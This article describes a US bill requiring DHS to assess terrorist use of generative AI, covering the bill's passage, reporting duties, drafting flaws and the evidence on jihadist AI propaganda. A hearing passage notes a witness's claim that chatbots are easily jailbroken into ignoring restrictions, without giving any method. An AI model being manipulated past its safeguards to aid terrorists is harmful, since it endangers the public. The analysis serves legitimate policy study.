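# The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act

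## The bill and its path through Congress

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) is a U.S. bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report every year on terrorist use of generative AI. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House Subcommittee on Counterterrorism and Intelligence, introduced it in February 2025. The House passed it that November. It then went to a Senate committee, where it apparently remained at the start of December 2026. The bill will expire if it is not enacted before that Congress ends in early January 2027.

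Generative AI models, such as chatbots and image generators, produce new text, images, audio, video or other content from patterns in their training data. The bill's sponsors worry chiefly about the use of these models by foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs), which are foreign groups, such as ISIS and al-Qaeda, that the US government has designated under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. DHS would prepare the yearly assessment in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. DHS would also have to review what fusion centers have gathered on the subject and share information with them. Fusion centers are state or local offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information on threats.

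### Through the House committee

Pfluger introduced the bill on February 27, 2025, with two fellow Republicans, Michael Guest of Mississippi and Gabe Evans of Colorado. Pablo José Hernández of Puerto Rico, a Democrat, joined later, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), the bill's official catalogue entry, lists him as an additional sponsor. Based on these four sponsors, LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), a legislative tracker's page on the bill, labels it "Slight Partisan," though no member of either party has voted against it on the record.

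On the day it was introduced, the bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security and to Pfluger's own subcommittee, which held a hearing on March 4 about terrorists' online recruitment. On March 25 the subcommittee held a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on, and forwarded the bill to the full committee by voice vote. At its own markup on September 3, the full committee replaced the whole text with a substitute and approved the result 21 to 0, the only vote count in the bill's history.

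The House Committee on Homeland Security filed its written report, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), as House Report 119-373 on November 12. The committee made its case for the bill in four short paragraphs, which cite no incidents or figures. It named ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas as groups that use generative AI to mass-produce propaganda, and argued that the danger called for regular assessments and better coordination with law enforcement.

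### Passage on November 19, 2025

A week later the House took up the bill under suspension of the rules, a faster procedure for measures that House leaders expect to meet little opposition. It limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, but it requires a two-thirds vote of the members voting instead of a simple majority.

Guest controlled 20 minutes of debate for the Republicans and Daniel Goldman of New York controlled 20 for the Democrats, but they used little of that time. According to the time marks in the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript, the motion, speeches and vote took about ten minutes in total. The House took up the bill between one on terrorist threats from Syria and another on school security.

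Nobody spoke against the bill. Guest told the House that ISIS and al-Qaeda had already used generative AI to make propaganda for online recruitment. Goldman spoke more generally, saying that AI speeds up people's work and has brought breakthroughs in medicine, but also biased algorithms and deepfake videos. He described the bill as requiring DHS to analyze incidents in which FTOs used AI to spread extremist messages and to "recruit, radicalize, or plot attacks." The mention of plotting attacks goes further than the bill's text, which requires DHS to analyze only incidents involving propaganda and recruitment or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DHS could also cover a plot to use a truck or a homemade bomb, but the bill does not require it to.

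Pfluger spoke longest. Citing his subcommittee's hearing, he said that terrorist organizations had "without a doubt" built generative AI into their operations. The bill's second section is more cautious. It is a statement of opinion with no legal force, in which Congress would declare that the challenges posed by terrorist use of the technology "are not well understood." The two claims are compatible, because it can be clear that ISIS supporters make propaganda with AI but unclear how much difference it makes. That uncertainty gives Congress a reason to ask for a report every year. Pfluger closed by hoping for similar action from the Senate "in the very near future," Goldman replied that the bill made "a ton of common sense," and both sides yielded the rest of their time.

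The House then passed the bill by voice vote. In a voice vote, members call out aye or no, and the presiding officer judges by ear which side has prevailed (here, whether two-thirds were in favor). No count is taken and no names are recorded. Representative August Pfluger's office announced the same day, in *PASSED*, that the bill had "passed unanimously by voice vote." The official record does not show whether the vote was unanimous. Any member could have asked for a recorded vote, and a fifth of those present could have forced one, so the bill evidently had no determined opponents in the chamber. The views of members who took no part are unknown, and there is no record of a particular representative's position on H.R. 1736 unless that representative sat on the committee.

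Republican leaders praised the bill in the same release. Speaker Mike Johnson linked it to the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans, which killed 14 people. He blamed the attack on terrorist propaganda but did not say that AI had played a part. Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, urged the Senate to send the bill to President Trump. The Senate received the bill on November 20 and referred it to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

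### The price of a report

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of legislation, published its estimate for the bill, *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), on October 16, before the floor vote. CBO expected DHS to spend less than $500,000 from 2026 to 2030, mostly on writing the reports, and noted that the reporting requirement would end six years after enactment. The bill provides no money, so any spending would depend on congressional appropriations.

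CBO's estimate of half a million dollars over five years works out to at most $100,000 a year, probably less than the salary and benefits of one experienced intelligence analyst. CBO based the figure on the cost of similar activities, so it is more of a rule of thumb than a study of this particular assignment. Still, such a low figure implies that DHS would mainly write up what it and other agencies already know. It leaves little money for new intelligence collection and none for a serious program of testing AI models.

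The House committee argued in its report that sharing more information through fusion centers would "help to close critical gaps in national security." CBO expected the provision's cost to be insignificant because DHS already receives and distributes information from the centers. The provision would use these existing channels, but it might change what DHS looks for, since the department would have to identify and circulate material on generative AI.

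The estimate also helps explain why the bill met so little resistance. CBO found that the bill would impose no mandates on the private sector or on state or local governments. AI developers and social media companies would have no new duties, and neither would the states, which own the fusion centers. The bill would require only a small amount of work, all of it by federal agencies.

### In the Senate

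Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced S. 4762 on June 11, 2026, nearly seven months after H.R. 1736 reached the Senate. S. 4762 is a companion bill, meaning one introduced in the other chamber with the same or nearly the same text. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming was an original cosponsor. The We Vote Project's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), a civic website's summary of the bill, lists Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as a second cosponsor. This is consistent with LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), the tracker's page for the Senate version, which lists three Republican sponsors and no Democrats.

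Scott announced the bill in *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2026), where Lummis recommended it as a way to understand the threat "without limiting the innovation" that keeps America ahead. She is right that the bill wouldn't limit innovation, since it regulates nothing. This also suggests why a reporting requirement appeals to legislators who take the threat seriously but don't want to regulate AI companies.

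The duties in the two bills are nearly identical. Scott's office posted a draft of the Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, which would require DHS to analyze the same two kinds of incident for the same six congressional committees, publish an unclassified version and brief the committees within 30 days. The differences are in layout, with the definitions moved to the front and long paragraphs split into short ones. The draft also repeats a misprint from the House text, a heading that reads "Entitles" instead of "Entities." Its first page places it in the first session of this Congress, so Scott's staff probably had it some months before he introduced it.

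S. 4762 gives the proposal sponsors in the Senate, but senators could take up H.R. 1736 instead at any time. If they passed the House bill without changes, it would go straight to the president, while S. 4762 would have to pass both chambers. As of early September 2026, LegiScan listed no action on the House bill after its referral in November 2025 and none on the Senate bill after its referral in June 2026. There has been no sign since then of a hearing, markup or vote on either bill.

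Small bills that stall in this way sometimes become law as part of larger ones, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026, as the House Republican Conference announced in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a version, and Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

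None of the more than 300 House floor amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the party's running list for the defense bill, would have added the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. Pfluger proposed seven amendments of his own, on subjects including health coverage for departing service members and the title of the Air Force Academy's dean. The Act's subject matter was no obstacle, since the House accepted an amendment that would move DHS's Office of Bombing Prevention to another part of the department. It also accepted one that would have the Secretary of Defense report on AI-powered attacks, scams and fraud against military installations, which is similar to what Pfluger wants from DHS. A provision can also enter the defense bill through the House committee's draft, the Senate's version, or the final compromise negotiated between the two chambers.

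Little time remains for any of these routes, because the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. The Senate can still pass an uncontroversial bill in an afternoon by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block that by objecting. If the bill lapses, the House's vote and the committee's 21 to 0 vote will have no further effect, and supporters will need to introduce a new bill in the next Congress and take it through committee again. In the Senate, it would probably go to the same committee under a different chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who plans early hearings on AI risks, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Scott's version does not yet have a Democratic sponsor.

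## What DHS would have to report

The bill's third section contains all of its duties, most of which fall on the Secretary of Homeland Security. Every year the Secretary would have to send six congressional committees an assessment of the threats to the United States from the "use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism" (the wording in the Congressional Record). Four of the committees deal with homeland security and intelligence. The other two, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, write much of the law on technology companies.

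Each assessment would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which an FTO or an individual "used or attempted to use" generative AI to spread violent extremist messaging and help radicalize and recruit people to violence, or to become better able to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Failed attempts count, so DHS would have to include a case in which a chatbot refused to help someone with a nerve agent, provided DHS knew about it. Often it would not know, because the AI developer holds the record of the conversation and the bill gives DHS no power to demand it.

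The bill does not define "incident" or require DHS to count incidents. An incident could be a single video or a year's output from an ISIS media channel, so readers could compare one year with the next only if DHS chose a method and kept to it. The bill also joins messaging and recruitment with "and," so a very literal reading could exclude a video that glorified an attack but did not try to recruit anyone. The House Committee on Homeland Security evidently did not intend this, since its report on the bill lists messaging separately from radicalization and recruitment.

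DHS would also have to recommend "appropriate measures" to counter the threats from these organizations and individuals. It could address its recommendations to Congress, to AI developers or to itself, and nobody would have to act on them or reply.

### The public version, the annex and the briefing

DHS would have to submit each assessment in unclassified form and post it on a public website, though the bill sets no deadline for posting. It could add a classified annex. The unclassified part could not contain anything marked "For Official Use Only," a label for unclassified information that an agency considers too sensitive to publish. It also could not contain anything that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold, such as a company's confidential business information or records whose release could interfere with a prosecution. The public version might therefore omit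 an AI company's account of a user it had banned, or an open court case.

These limits apply to the unclassified part itself, not just the copy on the website, so DHS apparently could not give the committees a fuller unclassified version and keep it off the internet. It would have to put sensitive material in the annex, save it for the briefing or leave it out.

The Secretary would have to brief the committees within 30 days of submitting each assessment. A committee could also decide, after consulting the Secretary, that the head of another agency, such as the director of the FBI, should attend. The briefings may be the most useful part of the arrangement for legislators, because they could ask about anything the assessment left out.

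### Sharing information

DHS would exchange information with fusion centers separately from the assessment and add the centers' findings to its own information as appropriate. The FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the other intelligence agencies would have to share with DHS their information on terrorist use of generative AI. The Secretary could extend this duty to any other relevant federal agency. The assessments would stop after six years, but the sharing duties would have no end date.

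The information-sharing requirements are loosely drafted. The bill requires the FBI to share information for DHS's work with fusion centers, not for the assessment, although DHS could use the same information for both. The bill also sets no schedule or minimum for sharing, so an agency that already sends DHS its reports could argue that it complies.

The House text also leaves unclear what DHS would send to the fusion centers. It refers only to "such information," which could include material from the FBI. Scott's Senate draft defines it as information the centers themselves had gathered, so DHS would have to share other centers' findings with each center but would not have to share the FBI's.

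### How old the incidents would be

If the bill became law on December 15, 2026, the first assessment would be due by December 15, 2027, and would cover incidents from calendar year 2026. Five more would follow annually. The last would be due by December 15, 2032, and would cover incidents from 2031.

On the first due date, incidents from 2026 would be about eleven and a half to 23 and a half months old. The briefing could come as late as January 14, 2028, more than two years after the earliest incidents. DHS would not have to analyze an incident from January 2027 until the second assessment, in December 2028.

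The delay depends partly on the date of enactment, because the deadline is counted from that date, while the assessment covers incidents from the previous calendar year. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the first assessment would be due on January 2, 2028, and an assessment submitted that day would cover 2027. The oldest incident would be only about a year old, but DHS would have two days after the year ended to finish the assessment. DHS could avoid the rush by submitting in late December 2027, but the assessment would then cover 2026.

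These are minimum requirements, so DHS could include newer incidents or submit early. It could also submit late, since the bill has no penalty for missing a deadline. In early 2026, three semiannual reports to Congress from DHS's civil rights office were overdue, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026), a critical account by two organizations that work on migration and human rights. That office had lost most of its staff, so the delay may be weak evidence of how DHS would handle a report on terrorism.

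### What changed in committee

The version sent to the House Committee on Homeland Security in February 2025 differed from this one in several ways. Pfluger made the changes in his own substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* (2025), dated August 27, a week before the full committee's markup.

| | Introduced text | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
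| First assessment | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Technology | "Generative artificial intelligence applications" | "Generative artificial intelligence" |
| Users | FTOs and "any entity engaged in terrorism" | "A foreign terrorist organization or individual" |
| Legal and civil liberties check | Three named DHS offices, before release | Coordination by the Secretary |
| Classified annex | Only to protect intelligence sources and methods | No stated limit on its purpose |
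| Public version | The whole unclassified part | The same, but without "For Official Use Only" or FOIA-exempt information |
| FBI and intelligence agencies | No duty to share | Must share information with DHS |

Pfluger gave reasons for two of these changes in his prepared remarks for the markup, which his office published in *Rep. Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Advanced by House Committee*. He wanted to give DHS a full year to coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence's office and share staff and resources. This is a reasonable argument for the first assessment, which DHS would have to plan from scratch. But later deadlines follow from the first, so the change would delay every assessment by about six months. With enactment on December 15, 2026, the introduced text would have required the first assessment by June 13, 2027, when the oldest incident would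 have been about 17 and a half months old.

He also said that dropping "applications" would let DHS look at generative AI in systems other than "applications like ChatGPT." For instance, an extremist group might build a recruitment bot on a downloaded model. The change makes it clearer that DHS can look at such systems but probably has little legal effect, because the introduced text already defined "generative artificial intelligence applications" as a class of AI *models*. The substitute applies the same definition, word for word, to "generative artificial intelligence."

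The definition is less clear about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most run on models that generate text or code, and the definition includes "other digital content," so DHS could reasonably cover them. But Pfluger treated agentic AI as a separate technology in a March 2026 letter to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

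His prepared remarks did not explain the other changes. There is a plausible case for a broader annex. An account of how someone got useful advice on a pathogen from a chatbot could help the next person who tries, even if it revealed nothing about how the government learned of it. Under the introduced text, DHS could not have moved such an account to the annex for that reason. But a broader annex would make it harder for the public to tell whether an assessment was thin because there were no incidents to report or because much of the material had been moved to the annex.

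### The civil rights office

The bill as introduced would have required three DHS offices to review each assessment before it left the department: the Office of the General Counsel, the Privacy Office and the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. Less than a month after Pfluger introduced the bill, DHS began dismantling the civil rights office. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quoted the department as saying that this office and two others "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations." The office had 147 staff before the cuts of March 21, 2025, and DHS laid off all but three of its employees on May 23, according to Isacson and colleagues.

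DHS did not abolish the office, which federal law requires it to have. It told a court in May that it would rebuild the office with a head, 20 full-time employees and a person to write reports, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2025). In June, Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights (2025), which was suing DHS over the cuts, put the staff at about 22. That matches the total in the department's plan, so it may be the number of planned posts rather than of people working there. In December, a DHS official testified that the office had two full-time employees besides its leaders, and the equivalent of 25 to 30 full-time contractors.

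When Pfluger offered his substitute in September, the office still existed but had lost most of its capacity. That may be why the substitute no longer relied on it, though there is no direct evidence. The substitute also dropped the other two offices, which suggests that Pfluger more generally wanted to let the Secretary decide who does the checking.

The Secretary would still have to ensure that each assessment complied with the law and with protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and could send drafts to all three offices. But the bill would no longer guarantee that anyone outside the Secretary's control saw a draft before release.

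### Who is covered

The change in whose use of AI DHS must analyze is harder to interpret. Three invented cases help to show what it does.

In the first example, an ISIS media team uses a voice generator to turn a recruitment speech into English. Both versions cover this use because ISIS is a foreign terrorist organization (FTO).

In the second, an American with no ties to any group makes AI videos that urge viewers to attack courthouses. If he goes on to plan an attack himself, he is a lone actor, meaning someone who plans or commits an attack without direction from a group. The introduced text covered "any entity engaged in terrorism," though "entity" is not a usual word for one person. The substitute's phrase, "foreign terrorist organization or individual," covers him if "individual" means any individual, but not if it means a foreign individual.

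The broader reading is probably better. "Foreign terrorist organization" is a fixed legal term, so applying "foreign" separately to something else is unnatural. The substitute also changed the bill's title from threats posed by terrorist organizations to threats posed by the use of generative AI for terrorism. Pfluger told the House that the country had to outmaneuver "any group or individual" seeking to harm it with the technology.

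However, the bill's opening statement of opinion mentions only FTOs. Guest said on the House floor that the assessments would cover "foreign terrorist organizations," and Senator Rick Scott's office said they would cover "designated terrorist organizations." If DHS followed the sponsors' descriptions, it could leave American lone actors out of the assessments.

In the third case, an American militia that has bombed a government building uses a chatbot to write recruitment messages. The introduced text clearly covered the militia as an "entity engaged in terrorism." The substitute does not cover the militia as an organization, and it could not become an FTO because it is not foreign. DHS could still treat the member who wrote the messages as an "individual." But if that word covers every member of every group, the bill hardly needed to mention FTOs, which is a reason to doubt that its drafters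 meant the word so broadly. The same problem arises with foreign groups that the government has not designated.

The narrowing may have been intentional. Even in March 2025, when the bill still covered any entity engaged in terrorism, Pfluger spoke only of FTOs in his published markup remarks (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). But broader wording was available in a bill on threats from Syria, which the House passed just before this one. That bill covers people affiliated with FTOs or with "specially designated global terrorist" groups, a separate sanctions category.

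The bill's definitions section contains a drafting error. The entry headed "foreign terrorist organization" defines the term "terrorist organization" instead, so the longer term, which most of the bill uses, is technically undefined. Because the entry refers to section 219, DHS would almost certainly still read both terms as meaning designated groups. Scott's draft repeats the error.

The broad reading of "individual" would require DHS to analyze Americans' use of AI to spread "violent extremist messaging," a phrase that the bill does not define and that could include speech the First Amendment protects. The assessment is supposed to concern terrorism threats, which should exclude most such speech, but someone would have to decide what to exclude. The bill as introduced gave the civil rights office a role in that decision.

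### Attacks with ordinary weapons

Some uses of generative AI to plan a terrorist attack fall outside the two uses that DHS would have to analyze. For example, a man who intends to drive into a crowd might ask a chatbot when a street market is busiest and where he could rent a heavy truck. DHS would have to analyze this kind of use only if he asked about something like releasing a toxic gas at the market, or made an AI video calling on others to attack it.

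The most important omission is plots with trucks, guns and homemade bombs. Fundraising is also missing, even though the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Pfluger's 'GenAI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act' in Newsweek* (2025) lists it among the ways groups like ISIS use new technology.

A defender of the bill could argue that Goldman was right in substance when he told the House that DHS would analyze plots. The assessment must address threats from the use of generative AI "for terrorism." The bill uses the definition of terrorism in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which covers crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Driving a truck into a crowd for a political cause easily meets that definition. The bill says each assessment "shall include" the two listed uses, but it doesn't limit assessments to them.

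By this argument, DHS could cover conventional plots and arguably should discuss them in general terms. But the bill requires DHS to examine incidents individually only for the two listed uses. An assessment with ten pages on propaganda, ten on CBRN weapons and a paragraph on everything else would probably comply, and DHS would have a reason to stop there because it would have little money for the work. The committees could object at the briefing, but they would be asking for more than the bill clearly requires.

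Congress could settle the matter by adding a third use to the list, such as planning or carrying out any other terrorist attack. Neither the substitute nor Scott's draft does so, although Scott's office announced his bill as one about groups that use AI to "plan potential attacks." In his letter to GAO, Pfluger asked more broadly how AI has changed the ability of "violent extremists and other illicit actors" to conduct terrorist activities. He did not limit the question to members of FTOs or to particular uses of AI.

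## The case made to Congress on propaganda and recruitment

Pfluger's subcommittee held a hearing titled "The Digital Battlefield" on March 4, 2025, five days after he introduced the bill. In its report on the bill, the House Committee on Homeland Security listed this as the hearing that "informed H.R. 1736." Pfluger opened by saying that the hearing's purpose was to identify how foreign terrorist organizations and others use the internet, online networks and generative AI to recruit people and radicalize them to violence.

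AI took up little of the hour and a half that followed (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Digital Battlefield*, transcript, 2025). One of the four witnesses devoted much of his opening statement to AI, another gave it a few sentences, a third mentioned it in passing and the fourth didn't mention it. Members asked mostly about content moderation, free speech, campus protests, drug cartels and staff cuts at the FBI and CIA.

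### What the witnesses told members

Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used much of his speaking time to warn about AI, although his written testimony was about attackers who mix several ideologies and grievances. He said that AI could tailor extremist content to an individual, create deepfake recruitment videos and power automated recruiters that respond to each person they talk to. He also warned that it could help plan attacks. He didn't expect built-in safeguards to stop this, because users can easily "jailbreak" a chatbot, or manipulate it into ignoring its restrictions. He offered to show members of Congress how in private. He told them the threats were "real today," but he named no group, video or recruit as an example.

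Aaron Zelin, who tracks Islamic State activity worldwide for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, was more cautious, saying there was little evidence of jihadists using AI for anything beyond propaganda. In his written testimony, he said supporters mainly used it to create the kind of online graphics they would previously have made in Photoshop. He still thought this mattered somewhat, since people without design skills could now make propaganda and become more involved in the ideology by doing so.

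Zelin also gave case counts for other technologies, but not for AI. He had counted 36 arrest cases worldwide since 2015 that involved jihadist use of cryptocurrency, 13 of them in 2024, and 15 cases since 2023 that involved Islamic State propaganda on TikTok.

Daniel Flesch of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, spoke about support for Hamas in the United States and did not mention AI. Kurt Braddock, who studies extremist persuasion at American University, mentioned it briefly. He recommended "inoculation," showing people weakened versions of extremist messages, along with counterarguments, before they see the real ones. He thought this would be particularly useful against AI-made propaganda, which is hard to recognize without training. He later said, in answer to a question, that people were still better than AI at judging ambiguous posts.

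Only one member, Eli Crane of Arizona, asked about terrorists' use of AI. He wanted to know how Congress should balance free speech against the danger of deepfakes. Gartenstein-Ross suggested legislating against deepfakes that harm individuals or pose an immediate threat, such as a fake video of a Koran desecration designed to start a riot.

At the markup in September, Pfluger said the subcommittee "found" that FTOs were producing "highly convincing propaganda videos to fabricate events," according to remarks published by his office. The hearing testimony gives this claim little support. Gartenstein-Ross had said that AI could make deepfake recruitment videos, but nobody described one that a terrorist group had made.

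### The adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross based his main argument on a "technology adoption curve," in which terrorists fail with a new technology at first, then experiment, adapt and eventually succeed. By this reasoning, the government should start watching while groups' AI propaganda is still clumsy, because they will get better. The argument therefore did not depend on how well terrorists were using AI in 2025.

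He said that social media, encryption and drones had all followed this pattern. He didn't detail the three cases, but other sources do. Zelin's written testimony describes how jihadists moved from web forums to Twitter, where the Islamic State used bots, hashtags and an app that posted automatically from supporters' accounts. After Twitter cracked down in 2015, the group shifted to Telegram, an encrypted messaging service. Gartenstein-Ross later told members that Islamic State planners had used encryption to stay in touch with attackers until the moment they struck. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 study by Broekaert and Clarke of how the Islamic State innovates, describes how the group learned to use drones to drop explosives and observe artillery fire.

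Broekaert and Clarke divide the curve into four phases: flawed early use, iteration, a breakthrough, and competition with the governments and companies trying to stop the terrorists. Commercial improvements drive part of the iteration, because terrorists get a better model whenever a developer releases one. This makes the curve more worrying for AI than for a technology that terrorists must develop themselves.

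The curve is weaker as a forecast. All three examples are technologies that terrorists mastered, so they can't show how often groups try something and drop it. The curve is also hard to disprove because it has no timetable, so poor AI propaganda fits the early phases and good propaganda would fit the later ones. Progress can also reverse. Broekaert and Clarke note that the Islamic State's car bombs got worse toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died.

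In the 2026 CSIS policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that most terrorist groups are cautious about new technology because failed experiments waste scarce resources and expose members to surveillance. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

Still, the curve is a reasonable argument for paying attention, which is all the bill requires DHS to do. Pfluger made a similar case in his letter to GAO. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) quotes him as predicting that extremists "will inevitably seek inventive ways to exploit these emerging technologies."

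Gartenstein-Ross endorsed the bill at the hearing but confused it with another. He gave roughly the right name, then said it would have DHS assess how terrorists use "encrypted, cloud-based communication platforms." That describes Pfluger's Countering Online Radicalization and Terrorism Act, which would require yearly assessments of terrorist use of foreign messaging apps such as Telegram. Pfluger had reintroduced it that February, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Pfluger Announces Legislation, Hearing to Tackle Terror Threats* (2025). Gartenstein-Ross's argument for monitoring applies to either bill.

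### What the Democrats emphasized

Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that online radicalization was one of the largest threats to the country. But he wanted to include domestic extremists, whom the bill might not cover. He cited the Terrorgram Collective, a neo-fascist Telegram network whose alleged leaders federal prosecutors had charged in September 2024, and the white supremacist who killed ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022.

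Magaziner also told the hearing that the FBI and DHS "must" develop a strategy for sharing information about extremist threats with social media and gaming companies. He and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had asked GAO to examine how the two agencies share this information, and GAO reported in January 2024 that neither had a strategy for doing so. H.R. 1736 does not address this problem, and it would not require DHS to share any information with the companies.

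Thompson blamed the platforms in a written statement that did not mention AI. He accused Elon Musk of letting pro-Nazi accounts flourish on X and of profiting from them. Zelin agreed that moderation had worsened since Musk bought the company, though he said jihadist content was still less widespread than in 2015. Moderation matters to the argument about AI because an extremist who can make a hundred videos in an afternoon may still reach few people if platforms remove the videos quickly.

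### What jihadists have made with AI

Supporters of the bill argue that terrorist groups use generative AI, that it makes their propaganda more plentiful or more persuasive, and that this brings them more recruits or leads to more attacks.

There is good evidence that jihadists use generative AI. Broekaert and Clarke first saw Islamic State supporters using AI-generated images in 2023. In March 2024, after Islamic State gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, a supporter circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader reported the massacre. In SITE Intelligence Group's *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024), its founder Rita Katz counted five more videos in the series by mid-May. Supporters have also used AI to make chants and translate text. MEMRI (2025), an institute that monitors jihadist media, says it has studied the use of AI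 by groups including Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hezbollah.

Sympathizers produce much of this material. Broekaert and Clarke say only that official Islamic State outlets "appear to have" used AI for images and translation. The Soufan Center's *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024) credits the Islamic State with a 2023 guide to using generative AI securely, but this is probably the article on using ChatGPT safely that Broekaert and Clarke trace to the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that supports the group.

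Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has shown the clearest official interest in AI. In June 2025 its magazine declared using AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted that ruling but left the rest of the article in circulation. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's advice shallow. Another article suggested asking a chatbot for halal business ideas, such as a modest fashion company.

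By early 2026, AI was a familiar tool for jihadists but had not changed what they did. In 2023, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found little evidence of systematic AI use. Its director, Adam Hadley, has since said that terrorists are using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities," as ADF Magazine (2026) reports.

### The "workshops"

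Supporters of the bill have repeatedly cited AI "workshops" as a sign that terrorists take the technology seriously, and the claim has grown over time.

The account of an AI workshop seems to originate with the Islamic Media Cooperation Council, a media group aligned with al-Qaeda. On February 9, 2024, the council announced an "artificial intelligence workshop" to develop skills "in media work in particular, and other fields," according to SITE Intelligence Group. Katz reported only the announcement. That July, Elnaggar (2024) wrote in *AI-powered terrorism* that the council had held the workshop on February 9, which may be a loose reading of the announcement. Neither account describes what the workshop taught or who attended.

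Lawmakers came to describe one workshop, announced by a sympathetic media group, as several workshops run by al-Qaeda and ISIS. In February 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee stayed fairly close to the original account, saying that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda had "launched a workshop" the year before. By September, Rep. August Pfluger was telling colleagues that "known terrorist organizations such as ISIS and al-Qaeda" had held workshops to train their members. *Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Passes the U.S. House*, published by his office, repeated this in November, and Senator Rick Scott's office did so in June 2026.

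None of these statements cites a source for adding ISIS, though the addition may be correct. CSIS notes that ISKP has reportedly held AI training courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. That report is secondhand, but it supports the addition better than anything the bill's sponsors have offered.

Within a week of announcing the workshop, the council and a partner released a 50-page Arabic guide to chatbots. MEMRI's *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots* (2024) identifies it as a translation of four English-language online articles, as the guide's first page acknowledges. Katz found material in it from *Wired* and LinkedIn. Byman and Subrahmanian quote a report that an al-Qaeda affiliate had offered "a how-to guide for using chatbots to radicalize potential recruits," apparently this one. The guide shows that al-Qaeda's supporters were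 curious about chatbots, but it's weak evidence that they knew how to recruit with one.

### More propaganda, or better propaganda?

AI clearly reduces the time and labor needed to produce propaganda. Katz writes that one person can now finish in hours what once took teams of writers, editors, translators and designers weeks or months. There is probably more propaganda as a result, but there seems to be no good public estimate of how much jihadist propaganda is made with AI, and six newsreader videos in about seven weeks is not a large number.

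Translation is one of the benefits of AI that analysts mention most, but the Islamic State already had volunteers for this. Zelin's testimony lists outlets that translate its material into 17 languages, including English, Russian, Hausa and Dhivehi, and he says the group worked in even more languages a decade ago, before these AI tools existed. AI would save the volunteers time and might replace some of them. It could make more difference to a small group with no translators, or in the African and Central Asian languages that platforms moderate badly.

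It is less clear that AI makes propaganda more persuasive. The House committee's report on the bill stressed deception, warning that AI-generated content can "create false realities" and is increasingly hard to tell from fact. But Katz concluded that the supporters behind the newsreader videos wanted to make the Islamic State's usual message look more professional, not to fool anyone. In the first video, the artificial presenter read out a report from the group's own news agency word for word. Supporters then argued about whether their religion allowed such videos, and in later ones they blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on depicting living beings.

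Deception could matter more in the confusion after an attack, when a fake video might set off panic or reprisals before anyone could check it. Byman and Subrahmanian consider this one of the more dangerous uses. But they point out that most propaganda fails and AI "does not guarantee persuasive success."

The closest thing to evidence of persuasion in Katz's report comes from neo-Nazis. A propagandist known as Flood used a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice to read *Mein Kampf*. A commenter on one of his livestreams called the series "life changing," and another said the reading made the book accessible. These people were already watching a neo-Nazi's livestream, so their praise is weak evidence that the recording would win over anyone else.

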